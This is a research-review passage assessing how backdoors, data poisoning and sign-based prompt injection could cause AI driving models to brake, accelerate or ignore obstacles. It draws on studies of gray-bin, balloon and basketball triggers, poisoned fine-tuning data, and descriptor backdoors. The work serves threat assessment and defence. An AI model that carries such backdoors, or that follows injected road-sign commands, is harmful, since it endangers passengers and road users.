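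Companies share driving models on public sites. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA and announced a planned release on Hugging Face. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that a ten-billion-parameter version is now there, and that NVIDIA named the carmakers Lucid and JLR and the ride-hailing company Uber among the interested companies. So parts of the industry will at least consider an open model from another company, but this doesn't show that they would adopt one from an unknown uploader. An attacker would have to break into NVIDIA's account, or fine-tune a copy of the model and persuade a developer to prefer it to the original.

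The backdoor would also have to survive any further training by the developer. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion*, Alpamayo models do not run directly in vehicles but act as teachers for smaller production models, which developers train to imitate them in a process called distillation. If the scenes used for distillation never contain the trigger, the smaller model is never trained on the teacher's dangerous answer and may not learn it. Neither the bin study nor the image study reports a test of this. The nearest evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, whose traffic-sign backdoor survived partial retraining in a weaker form, but they retrained the same network rather than distilling it into a new one.

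A backdoor could also come from a supplier, which is the route the image study assumes. Carmakers do buy driving systems from other firms. For example, XPENG (2026), a Chinese carmaker, announced that Volkswagen would be the first customer in China for its VLA 2.0 system. Nothing suggests any tampering in that case, and a named supplier with a contract has far more to lose than an anonymous uploader, so the realistic worry is a rogue employee or a break-in at the supplier.

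An attacker could also alter the data that others use to train the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied how feasible this is less than they have studied the poisoning of public web text. Such an attack could affect even a manufacturer that trains all its models itself.

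The access requirement is a serious obstacle, but an attacker could plausibly meet it. The public upload seems most plausible against research groups and small developers, while an insider or a contractor's data seems a more plausible route against a large manufacturer. None of these studies estimates how likely any of the routes is.

### How few poisoned examples it takes

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make attacks on enormous datasets impractical. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack worked if the trained model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

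The poisoning attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or fewer than two words in a million.

Driving developers usually start from an existing model, so the fine-tuning results matter more here. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The model also kept refusing when the phrase was similar to the trigger but wrong. GPT-3.5, one of the models in the bin experiment, showed the same dependence on the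 number of poisoned examples.

This weakens the objection that the bin study used too high a share of backdoored examples to go unnoticed. Jiao and colleagues used 42 trigger scenes, about fifty ordinary scenes and 21 near-miss scenes, so more than a third of the training examples carried the backdoor. Any manufacturer would notice that proportion in its own data. But if the number of backdoored examples matters more than their share, a few dozen might still work among tens of thousands.

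The evidence shows only that these backdoors might be a practical threat. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours set off by fixed phrases and leave open whether complex behaviour needs more data. The gray-bin backdoor also depended on near-miss scenes and control over the written reasoning. A contractor who supplies complete training examples could provide both, but someone who can only plant text on the web could not.

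Further training on clean data also weakened the backdoor in one of their experiments, in which a trigger made the model switch from English to German. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a product.

### What language models do in vehicles in 2026

A backdoor in a text-only decision model is a direct danger only to vehicles that have one. Manufacturers' own documents describe other designs.

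Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, explains its system in the most detail. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on Waymo's driving data, interprets rare and complicated scenes from camera images. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's path. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists written rationales and other text as one kind of output, alongside numerical representations and detected objects.

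Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the vision-language model's contribution as "hints". The company finds that such models alone are too slow for real-time control and too poor at judging space. Still, in Waymo's example, the model's signal prompts the car to take another route or turn around when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even though the lanes around it are clear. A backdoor in the model might suppress such a warning or raise a false one. The effect on driving would depend on how much weight the decoder gives the hints, which Waymo does not disclose.

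Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, makes a similar distinction. Its language-based model gives "structured semantic guidance" to the planner but does not control the vehicle or produce a path.

Two Chinese manufacturers have put large driving models into cars they sell. XPENG began with the usual chain, in which the system turns what it sees into language and the language into an action. VLA 2.0 removes the language step and goes straight from images to driving decisions. Monika reports in *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*, on the trade site Gasgoo, that the company's chief executive confirmed owners would start receiving the system in March. XPENG still classes it as supervised, meaning that a human driver remains responsible.

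The other is Li Auto, whose MACH VLA model is in mass production, according to the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The model combines lidar with camera images and handles perception, prediction and planning. Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026) reports that version 2.0 began reaching nearly one million users on that date. Li Auto also installs a separate AI agent that the company says can operate vehicle hardware by itself. The company doesn't explain in the announcement whether that includes anything related to driving.

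NVIDIA's Alpamayo comes closest to a system that reasons in words before it acts. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the model receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, then writes out a chain of reasons for a driving decision. A second component generates the path from the first model's entire internal state. The path does not depend on the words alone, because that state also holds information from the images. NVIDIA says the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a learned driving system in parallel with a conventional safety system.

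In each of these designs, sensor data can influence the driving decision without first becoming text. As far as these documents show, the design in the bin experiment, where the decision model receives only a written description, is still confined to research. The documents cover only a few firms, come from companies promoting their products, and give little detail about how strongly the language part influences the car. Still, they are good evidence against applying the bin results directly to cars on sale in 2026. Experiments on models that take images as input are more relevant to those cars.

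### A sign that misleads an untampered model

Experiments support the claim that easier attacks exist. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with short written commands in view of vision-language models that nobody had tampered with. Their attacker cannot touch the vehicle or its software, but knows the model's instructions and can send queries to the same model beforehand. The researchers used a language model to suggest wordings, then searched automatically for combinations of words and colours that worked across many images.

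For driving, the researchers used DriveLM, which asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action. They added the signs digitally to nuScenes images. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 81.8% of cases. It worked equally well on images they had not used to design the signs. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer on those images only 2.1% of the time.

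The attack had less effect on InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, than its 51.3% success rate on new images suggests. The model gave the attacker's answer for 33.1% of those images even without the sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and tested them with a small robot car whose path another robot blocked. The correct instruction from GPT-4o was to stop. It instructed the car to proceed in 87.8% of cases with a sign on the blocking robot, 92.5% with the sign off to the side, and 4.3% with no sign. One response mentioned a possible collision but still recommended proceeding because the sign suggested it was safe. The tests used photographs taken under varied lighting and from different positions, so this attack, unlike the gray bin attack, had to work through a real camera.

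Comparing the 81.8% with the 78% reported for the gray bin with GPT-3.5 cannot establish which attack is stronger. Both tests drew on nuScenes, but the two studies used different models, target actions and kinds of input.

The signs have weaknesses too. Passers-by can read them, which is partly why Burbano and colleagues also tried Chinese and Spanish. Simple signs sometimes failed. The study used general-purpose models not trained for driving, although the researchers doubt that such training alone would fix the problem. For a sign to affect a text-only decision model, the scenario descriptor would have to copy the sign's words into its description, and the study did not test such a system.

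For someone who wants to mislead a particular car today, a sign with a written command looks like the easier attack. But the backdoor could still do harm, because one defence that Burbano and colleagues propose, filtering written commands out of camera images, would not stop a trigger such as a gray bin.

Even if an attacker gets a tampered model into a vehicle, the two sides disagree about whether an object on a real road would appear in the text the model reads, and whether it would set off the backdoor reliably while similar objects would not. They also disagree about whether the backdoor would go unnoticed by the people who test the model, and whether the rest of the vehicle would stop the dangerous action.

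## Whether the object reaches the text

In the 2024 experiment, a language model wrote the bin into the test descriptions. On a road, the scenario descriptor would have to detect the bin, include it in the description, call it a bin, get its colour and position right, and finish in time to affect the decision. If any of these steps fails, the decision model receives a description of an ordinary street or a slightly different object, and will probably drive normally.

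Nobody seems to have measured how often a trash bin in the scene appears in the text description. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure how often vision-language models miss, misname or invent other things in driving scenes, which gives a rough idea of how error-prone the descriptions can be.

### Descriptors that have no word for a bin

A fixed template with no slot for roadside objects keeps the trigger out of the text, and so does a list of detected objects if the detector has no class for bins. *2COOOL* (2025) describes a workshop on hazards outside the classes that detectors are trained to recognise. Its organisers see promise in vision-language models, because a model trained on much of the web may recognise an object that nobody labelled in a driving dataset. Describing such objects would make cars safer in general, but it could also put a trigger into the text.

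### Describing or guessing

A fluent description is weak evidence that the model used the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of about 20,000 questions and answers on driving images. (Xie was also a lead author of the bin study.) They tested 12 models on clean images, on images degraded in 15 ways, such as by darkness, fog or rain, and with no visual information.

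Some multiple-choice questions asked how an object was moving. GPT-4o answered 59.0% of them correctly with the clean image and 59.5% with an all-black one. Random guessing would score about 33%, and people scored 93.3%. Each question included the camera that showed the object and the object's position in the picture, so GPT-4o could often infer the answer from how traffic usually moves. Some models did depend on the image. The largest Qwen2-VL model's score fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without it.

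DriveBench does not measure whether a model omits an object, because the question already points to it. Its result still matters for the trigger, because a descriptor that fills gaps with what streets usually contain will mention cars and lane markings but is unlikely to mention a gray bin in the lane.

### What models leave out

In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) counted the objects that three models omitted. They asked each model to list the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime photographs from nuScenes, and compared the answers with lists made by two people.

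| Model | Objects missed | Objects invented | Images with a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,123 | 154 | 22.9% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 1,591 | 252 | 28.7% |
| LLaVA | 2,862 | 1,418 | 7.8% |

All three models missed more objects than they invented, GPT-4o by almost 14 to 1. The count is strict, since a model that lists four cars in a queue of five has missed one. A lone bin in an empty lane may be easier to notice than that fifth car. But the models were told exactly which kinds of object to look for, and bins were not among them. The instructions also excluded everything on the sidewalk except traffic lights.

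A model that describes a scene in free text has no checklist of objects to report. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, tested models on street images from the Cityscapes dataset, using prompts such as "Describe the scene in this image." Qwen2-VL failed to mention at least one kind of safety-critical object, such as pedestrians or traffic signs, in 72% of the undamaged images. On average, 12% of the kinds of object it mentioned were not in the image. The 72% omission rate is less serious than it seems, because a description that covers every pedestrian but no traffic sign counts as a failure. Every omission rate in the study is a multiple of two percentage points, which suggests a test set of about 50 images.

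Models also sometimes detect an object but leave it out of their text. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that drive from camera images and write out their reasoning. Each CARLA simulator scene contained one important object, and the table gives the share of cases in which the written reasoning mentioned it. For the blocking car, the Alpamayo models had too few close-range observations to give a rate.

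| Object | Model | Over 20 m away | 10–20 m | Under 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | ORION | 38.5% | 25.4% | 100% |
| | Alpamayo R1 | 71.1% | 75.2% | 83.3% |
| | Alpamayo 1.5 | 75.9% | 75.8% | 86.0% |
| Stopped car, blocking the way | ORION | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| | Alpamayo R1 | 100% | 100% | – |
| | Alpamayo 1.5 | 100% | 100% | – |
| Stopped car, not blocking | ORION | 99.8% | 100% | 90.7% |
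| | Alpamayo R1 | 98.6% | 56.9% | 84.5% |
| | Alpamayo 1.5 | 99.3% | 71.7% | 81.7% |

The two Alpamayo models almost always mentioned a distant stopped car, but mentioned it much less often once it was clearly not in the way. Nguyen and colleagues call this a relevance filter. A descriptor with a similar filter would be more likely to report a bin in the lane than one at the kerb. In the bin study, the written-in text mentioned the bin in both positions.

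These texts are a driving model's own reasoning. A descriptor that writes for another model and has to list everything in view might omit less. The simulator also puts the Alpamayo models at a disadvantage, because NVIDIA trained them on real streets.

### Name, colour and position

Models seem to describe a street's general surroundings more accurately than the objects in it. *RoadscapesQA* (2026), a set of questions about Indian roads, reports hallucination rates of 50.8% to 61.6% when models described objects. For descriptions of the surroundings, the rate was 7.0% for GPT-4o and 6.2% for the small model Phi-3.5. Errors in describing objects would make an attack less reliable if its trigger depends on an object's details.

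In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception*, Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with fewer than four billion parameters, small enough to run on a car's computer. The models had to say whether a person in a real photograph was on the sidewalk, on a crosswalk or on the road. The best small model was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people and 33.3% for guessing. If a descriptor makes similar errors with bins, it will sometimes report that a bin on the kerb is in the lane, or that one in the lane is on the kerb.

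The models were better at colour, correctly naming that of a simulated traffic light in 73% to 82% of cases, where guessing would again be right one time in three. But a traffic light is bright and has only three possible colours, whereas a blue or green bin can look grey at dusk.

Theodoridis and colleagues deliberately left out questions about details such as a car's colour, because the answers are not crucial to driving. A developer might leave colours out of the descriptor's instructions for the same reason. The decision model would then receive the words "trash bin" without a colour, and Jiao and colleagues do not report how their backdoored models respond to such a description.

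### Distance, weather and time

For most of the small models, accuracy at detecting a pedestrian fell almost linearly as distance grew from 5 to 50 metres. Human viewers stayed accurate at long range in the simulated images. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, nearly always answered "no" when asked whether there were pedestrians, yet it was the best of the small models at counting them. The wording of a descriptor's instructions, as well as the view, can therefore affect whether it reports an object.

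Bad visibility has a less regular effect. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, added artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions to driving images and tested five recent models. On questions about the objects in nuScenes scenes, glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5%, while each of the others lowered it by less than two points. Lens obstructions reduced the accuracy of Alpamayo 1.5 the most, from 50.0% to 43.6%. On questions from French driving-theory tests, accuracy hardly changed for most models, perhaps because they could answer many of these from general knowledge.

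Discarding descriptions when the model is unsure looks unreliable. With glare, the average gap between Qwen3.5-9B's confidence and its accuracy widened from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points.

Darkness made little difference to Qwen2-VL in the tests by Cheng and Li. The model omitted a safety-critical kind of object in 70% of the darkest images and 72% of the clear ones. The strongest motion blur raised the rate to 86%. Darkness affected DeepLabV3+, a conventional perception network that assigns a class to every pixel, more clearly. Its average overlap with the correct areas fell from 77% to 26%. A template that relies on such a network could miss objects at night that it reports by day.

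Cheng and Li also covered up to a quarter of each image with a black rectangle, which raised the omission rate to between 74% and 84%, with no steady trend. A random rectangle does not simulate a van parked in front of a bin well. While the van hides the bin completely, no camera-based descriptor can report the bin.

For rain, *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) gives examples of errors instead of error rates. Models failed to report a vehicle making a U-turn directly ahead, and one of them, MiniCPM-o-2.6, described a tram that did not exist.

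The description also has to arrive in time. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues measured an average response time of six seconds over ten prompts per model. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 83 metres in that time, so a description of a bin 50 metres ahead would arrive after the car had passed it. A smaller model in the car could answer faster. According to Theodoridis and colleagues, a common computer for automated cars has at most 64 gigabytes of memory, while the large model they used for comparison, InternVL3-78B, needs about 156 gigabytes. The extra size did not always help much. At detecting people in real photographs, the large model scored 71.2% and the best small one 70.7%.

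### How much of this applies to a bin

Most of these rates are for vehicles, people, signs and traffic lights. *RoadscapesQA* gives one rate for object descriptions as a group, and none of the rates is specific to small roadside objects. The rates for bins could be worse, because bins are rarer in driving data, or better, because an object alone in a lane is conspicuous.

Two benchmarks come closer to testing whether the object reaches the text. One of them, *UniUGP* (2025), includes yes-or-no questions about whether a driving video contains small, rare objects, which it calls "long-tailed". Some are worded "Are there small items with long tails?", which a model could take literally. Even a correct "yes" would not show that the model would mention the object without being asked, or name it correctly.

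*ReactBench-AD* (2026) uses image editing to put an object in the car's path and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so any difference in the planned path must come from the object. The results cast doubt on whether current driving models react well to such hazards without special training. After a short round of fine-tuning on edited scenes, one model, ReCogDrive, braked much more reliably, including for kinds of object it had not trained on and in fully real scenes.

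The benchmark scores the path rather than a description, so it cannot show how often descriptions omit objects. But it suggests that a weakness with unexpected objects may be easy to fix. If the same is true of descriptors, an attacker cannot count on today's omissions lasting, and neither can a developer who regards them as protection.

### Multiplying the steps

The chance that a trigger object causes a dangerous action is a product of three probabilities:

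P(dangerous action) = P(described as needed) × P(dangerous decision, given that description) × P(nothing overrides the decision)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. In the worked example below, only the 0.78 comes from an experiment, the GPT-3.5 test with bins written into the text. The other values are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
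| The descriptor detects the bin | 0.80 |
| It includes the bin in the description | 0.60 |
| It calls the object a bin | 0.90 |
| It gives the right colour and position | 0.80 |
| The description arrives in time | 0.90 |
| **Described as needed (product of the five)** | **0.31** |
| The decision model chooses to accelerate | 0.78 |
| No other part of the vehicle stops the action | 0.50 |
| **Dangerous action** | **0.12** |

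Each step in the descriptor fails at most 40% of the time, but together the steps lose the trigger in more than two thirds of cases. The attack success rate falls from 78% in the text-only test to 12% on this hypothetical road. That would still be an intolerable rate for an attack that makes a car accelerate towards obstacles.

The formula leaves out activations caused by a wrong description. A backdoored model sometimes accelerates for near-miss objects, and descriptor errors can make this more common. GPT-3.5 accelerated in 12% of the near-miss scenes. If that rate holds for correctly described blue bins, and the descriptor calls one blue bin in ten gray, the rate for blue bins rises to 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.78, or about 19%. A descriptor that invents objects could set off the backdoor on an empty road. In CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about non-existent speed bumps and animals on a road without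 traffic, and got stuck there in all four runs.

### Several chances at the same object

A car describes the scene repeatedly as it drives. If it travels at 10 metres per second, makes one decision per second and can detect the bin from 50 metres away, it makes about five decisions before reaching the bin. If each decision had an independent 12% chance of producing a dangerous action, the probability of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.12)⁵, or just under half.

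However, the chances are connected across frames because the same descriptor processes the same bin in the same light. If it omits the object in one frame, it will probably omit it in the next. Suppose it describes the bin correctly in every frame during 31% of approaches and in no frame during the rest, while the later steps remain independent. The probability of at least one dangerous action is then 0.31 × (1 − 0.61⁵), or about 28%, where 0.61 is the chance that a correct description does not lead to a dangerous action. If the later steps also turn out the same way in every frame, the probability stays at 12%.

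Some frames also matter more than others. A wrong decision to accelerate may do little harm at 50 metres if the next decision is to slow down, but at 10 metres there may be no time for another decision. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, ORION mentioned a pedestrian in the lane in only a quarter of cases at 10 to 20 metres but in every case at closer range. A descriptor that behaved this way with a bin would report the trigger most often when the car had the least time to recover.

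### What the text stage filters out

Some triggers no longer work when the decision model receives a text description instead of the camera image. A faint pattern spread across the image, or an arrangement of coloured squares with no ordinary name, can set off a backdoor in the decision model only if it changes the words of the description. An uncompromised descriptor would probably leave out such a pattern or describe it as a sticker.

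Objects with ordinary names appear in the text description, which may even make them easier to recognise. Gray bins vary in shape, and each looks different from another angle or in another light. A model that takes images as input has to learn that these are all the same kind of object, whereas a text-only decision model receives the words "gray bin" every time. The attacker therefore does not need the exact bin from the training data, although any other gray bin on the street could also set off the backdoor.

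If the system stores its descriptions, the text also gives investigators a record they can read. They can see that the description mentioned a gray bin and that the model chose to accelerate, then delete the bin from the text and run the decision again. A model that plans a path directly from images produces no such description to edit. But the record contains only what the descriptor wrote, and DriveBench showed that a plausible description may have little to do with the image.

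### A backdoor in the descriptor

All this assumes that nobody has tampered with the descriptor. If it contains the backdoor, the trigger acts on the image before there is any text to filter. The descriptor could then leave out a pedestrian or report a red light as green, and even a decision model without a backdoor would choose an action that fits the false description rather than the real scene.

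*BackdoorVLM* (2025) tests five kinds of backdoor in two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Two kinds are especially relevant to a descriptor. In "concept substitution", the model calls one thing by another name in an otherwise normal answer. In "perceptual hijack", it responds as if it were looking at a different picture, chosen by the attacker. The attacks poisoned about 1% of the training examples.

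Success depended on the trigger. With a pattern blended into the picture, concept substitution worked in 70.2% of cases with LLaVA and 36.3% with Qwen, and perceptual hijack worked in 93.8% and 72.2%. A small patch, which is more like an object on a road, hardly worked. LLaVA produced the wrong concept in 17.1% of cases with the patch, but the same model also did so in 11.2% of cases without it. Perceptual hijack with the patch succeeded in only 0.6% of cases. Trigger words were much more reliable, but someone at the roadside cannot add words to the descriptor's instructions.

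*MTAttack* (Wang, Pang et al., 2025) achieved higher rates by computing the image patterns in advance. The attacker knows the model's image-processing component, which is often public, and adds poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data. On two collections of everyday photographs, a single pattern made the models give the attacker's false description in 98.1% to 100% of cases. Four patterns in the same model, each with its own false description, also succeeded in more than 98% of cases. The models' descriptions of clean images scored about as well as those from models attacked with the other methods in the comparison.

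Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could give a driving system different triggers for different weather, but they did not test driving scenes. Their triggers are also small digital changes to an image's pixels. To use one on a road, an attacker would need access to the camera feed or a physical version of the trigger that still worked as the car moved, and the study does not provide such a version. These experiments establish that a descriptor can carry a backdoor, but they are weak evidence that an ordinary object could activate it.

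A system with a template descriptor has the same weakness in its perception networks. Gu and colleagues tampered with a traffic-sign detector so that it reported a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign. If that output filled a slot in a template, the description would mention a speed limit instead of a stop sign, and the decision model would have no reason to stop. A detector that uses lidar, which measures shapes and distances with laser pulses, could also have a backdoor. It would receive little or no information about colour, so it could hardly distinguish a grey bin from a blue one of the same shape. If the system compares the lidar detector's output with a camera's before it writes the description, the camera might contradict the lidar detector's false report.

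Replacing the decision model with a clean copy would not remove a backdoor in the model that writes the scene descriptions. The stored text would mislead investigators, because it would show a reasonable decision for the scene described. They would need the original sensor recordings to find the fault, and even then they could mistake a false description for one of the many ordinary errors that descriptors without a backdoor make.

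## How reliably physical objects set off backdoors

The best evidence on how backdoors respond to objects in front of a camera comes from models that take images directly. These models must recognise the trigger from every angle and distance, which the text-only bin experiment did not require.

Several studies call their triggers physical because the objects could exist on a road, although the researchers only edited them into pictures. An edited-in object is usually large enough to see and plausibly placed, and the same program often makes the training and test pictures. These conditions may not hold when a camera films a real object from a moving car.

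### Edited pictures and real objects

Early research usually used a trigger pattern that had the same appearance and position in every picture. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), Li, Zhai and colleagues found that such backdoors work far less well when the pattern's appearance or position differs from training, as it would in front of a real camera. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reported better results against face recognition with real objects worn on the face. Those attacks were highly effective if the attacker controlled 15% to 25% of the training data, but a black earring worked less often as it moved off the face.

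An attacker can train a backdoor without photographing the real object that will set it off. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes earlier work in which real traffic cones set off backdoors in object detectors that had learned the trigger from digitally altered images.

*Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared a fixed picture with a real object as backdoor triggers for YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. The backdoors made the detector either miss everything in view or report masses of objects that were not there. One version learned a fixed picture of a basketball as its trigger. Another learned from pictures to which an image-editing model had added varied basketballs, and the researchers tested it with a real ball. The table shows how often each trigger worked in five distance bands between one and five metres from the camera.

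| Distance band | Fixed picture of a basketball | Real basketball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | 53.9% | 53.7% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 86.7% |
| 5 (farthest) | 0.0% | 40.5% |

The real ball also worked better when the viewing angle changed, averaging 76.3% compared with 47.9% for the picture. Both the training images and the test object differed between the two versions, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The frames in each band were consecutive, which makes them much less informative than the same number of separate photographs.

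Five metres is very close for a car, which at 50 km/h would cross all five bands in about 0.3 seconds. A larger object might work from farther away, since a metre-tall trash bin at 20 metres would look about as large as a basketball does at five. However, the success rate was already falling at the edge of the tested range.

In a text-based system with a template descriptor, a blinded detector would lead to a description of an empty road.

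### A balloon and a driving decision

*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, the 2024 image study, tested driving decisions with edited pictures and real photographs. The researchers put backdoors into two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They tried five triggers (a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant) and two dangerous answers, "brake suddenly" and "accelerate suddenly".

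The larger test used 1,000 nuScenes street images that the models had not trained on. With the trigger edited in, LLaVA gave the attacker's answer in about 74% of cases on average, ranging from 57.8% to 89.5% depending on the object and the answer. MiniGPT-4 averaged about 67%, ranging from 57.1% to 78.7%. On the original images, both models gave the dangerous answer in less than 4% of cases.

The same image-editing program made the training and test pictures, so a model could have learned to recognise traces of the editing instead of the object. The low false activation rates don't rule this out, because the researchers measured them on unedited images. Pictures with a different object edited in would have been a better check.

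The real photographs are better evidence than the edited ones. The researchers tested only LLaVA on them, using 25 photographs of cones, 25 of footballs and 100 of people holding a red balloon. The model recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of the balloon photographs (95% confidence interval about 85% to 96%), compared with 89.5% for edited-in balloons, so at least this backdoor did not depend on editing traces.

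The cone and football results are harder to use. They include a rate of 65%, which is impossible with 25 photographs because each photograph counts for four percentage points. Even the correct figures would have a wide margin of error with so few photographs.

The researchers took some of the photographs themselves and found others online. They varied the distances and surroundings, but people who photograph someone with a balloon usually make sure the balloon is easy to see. A car's camera may show the balloon small, blurred or half hidden.

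Consistent with this, the study's attack sometimes failed in visually complicated scenes, including one with many bicycles. The researchers give no failure rate for such scenes, so the size of the effect is unknown. In a text-based system, clutter would matter mainly because the descriptor has more objects to choose from in a busy street and might leave the trigger out.

LLaVA's 92% is also not directly comparable with the 78% that Jiao and colleagues measured for the gray bin with GPT-3.5. LLaVA had to find the balloon in the photograph before it could respond, so only its success rate depends on whether the model detected the object.

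Robot experiments provide more evidence with real objects. *AttackVLA* (2025) used a blue cube, together with a phrase in the instructions, as a trigger on a real robot. *FlowHijack* (2026) tested triggers such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer in simulation and on a real robot arm. The survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) concludes from similar work that backdoors can survive the move from digital training to physical robots.

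However, a robot arm works at close range in fairly steady light, so it can spot an object much more easily than a moving car can. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that even on robots, earlier attacks have trouble reliably completing the attacker's task when only a few training examples are poisoned.

An upside-down cup would be hard to use as a trigger in a text-based system. The descriptor would have to mention that the cup was upside down, but a description written for driving will often leave out the state of an object that is not in the way.

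### Firing at everything

A backdoor that activates too often is useless to an attacker who wants it to stay hidden. In the image study, the researchers trained the model on pairs of examples showing the same street, one with the trigger and the dangerous answer and one without the trigger and with the normal answer. When they left out the examples without the trigger, the model gave the dangerous answer in 98.4% to 100% of the pictures with a trigger, but also in 96.3% to 100% of those without one.

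The wording of the dangerous answers also affected how reliably the attack worked. When every poisoned example had the same stock answer, the attack succeeded in at least 95% of cases, but the model also gave the dangerous answer for 35% to 83% of ordinary pictures. With answers that fitted each picture, success fell to between 65% and 83%, and false activations fell to about 1% or less. The gray-bin backdoor similarly produced many false activations until Jiao and colleagues changed the training data.

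The study reports success rates of 89.5% in one table and 83.3% in another for what seems to be the same test (sudden acceleration with LLaVA and an edited-in balloon). Differences of a few points between objects or training methods therefore mean little.

Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *BEAT*, studied object triggers in two household simulators, where a robot sees the trigger from changing viewpoints as it moves. One trigger was a knife, which the backdoored robot was supposed to put on the sofa, and the other was a vase, which it was supposed to drop on the floor. Both objects were simulated, but unlike an object pasted into a single picture, they had a place in the room and could be far away or partly hidden.

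The researchers first used ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of normal and poisoned examples. They then added contrastive training, which shows the model the same moment with and without the trigger and rewards it for preferring the right action in each. They could not use contrastive training on GPT-4o because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not offer it for images.

| Trigger | Model | Attack success, ordinary | False activation, ordinary | Attack success, contrastive | False activation, contrastive |
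|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | Qwen2-VL-7B | 47.6% | 7.0% | 77.9% | 0% |
| Knife | InternVL3-8B | 46.5% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 0% |
| Knife | GPT-4o | 32.4% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Vase | Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.2% | 22.5% | 59.2% | 0% |
| Vase | InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 81.3% | 80.8% | 0% |
| Vase | GPT-4o | 55.8% | 19.5% | – | – |

Contrastive training improved both reliability and precision, so the two do not always trade off. After ordinary fine-tuning, InternVL often reported the vase in homes that had none. A model that confuses other things with the trigger will activate in the wrong places and may also miss the real trigger, and learning to tell them apart fixes both errors.

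Each zero came from about 100 scenes, so the true rate could still be about 3%. Those scenes also lacked the trigger without containing a deliberate substitute for it. The researchers did not replace the knife with a spatula or the vase with a jug, which would have been the equivalent of a blue bin.

Attack success in this study also understates how often the robot recognised the trigger, because the attacker's task took nine steps on average. With the knife, the robot sometimes started the task but then failed to navigate or to grasp the object. Most failures with the vase happened because the backdoor did not activate, for example when the vase was small in the picture or partly blocked. A driving backdoor needs only one wrong choice of manoeuvre, so it would avoid failures in later steps, but it would still be less reliable when the trigger was small or partly hidden.

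Unusual surroundings mattered less. Zhan and colleagues put the knife in bathrooms, gardens, garages and other places where it never appeared in the training data, and the backdoor still activated 92.3% of the time. If this carries over to driving, a backdoor could work on streets quite unlike those in the training data. However, the test covered only 27 tasks across five scenes, all of them simulated.

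### Near-miss objects on the road

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) is unusual among studies of image-based driving models in reporting near-miss results. The attack targeted a world model, a network that predicts the next few frames of video. A second network then uses those predictions to plan the car's path. The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet. The backdoored model predicted that the rider would vanish, and the unmodified planner tended to drive straight on.

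| Object in the recorded video | Rider vanishes and the planned path continues |
|---|---|
| Yellow rider, in all four frames | 86.2% |
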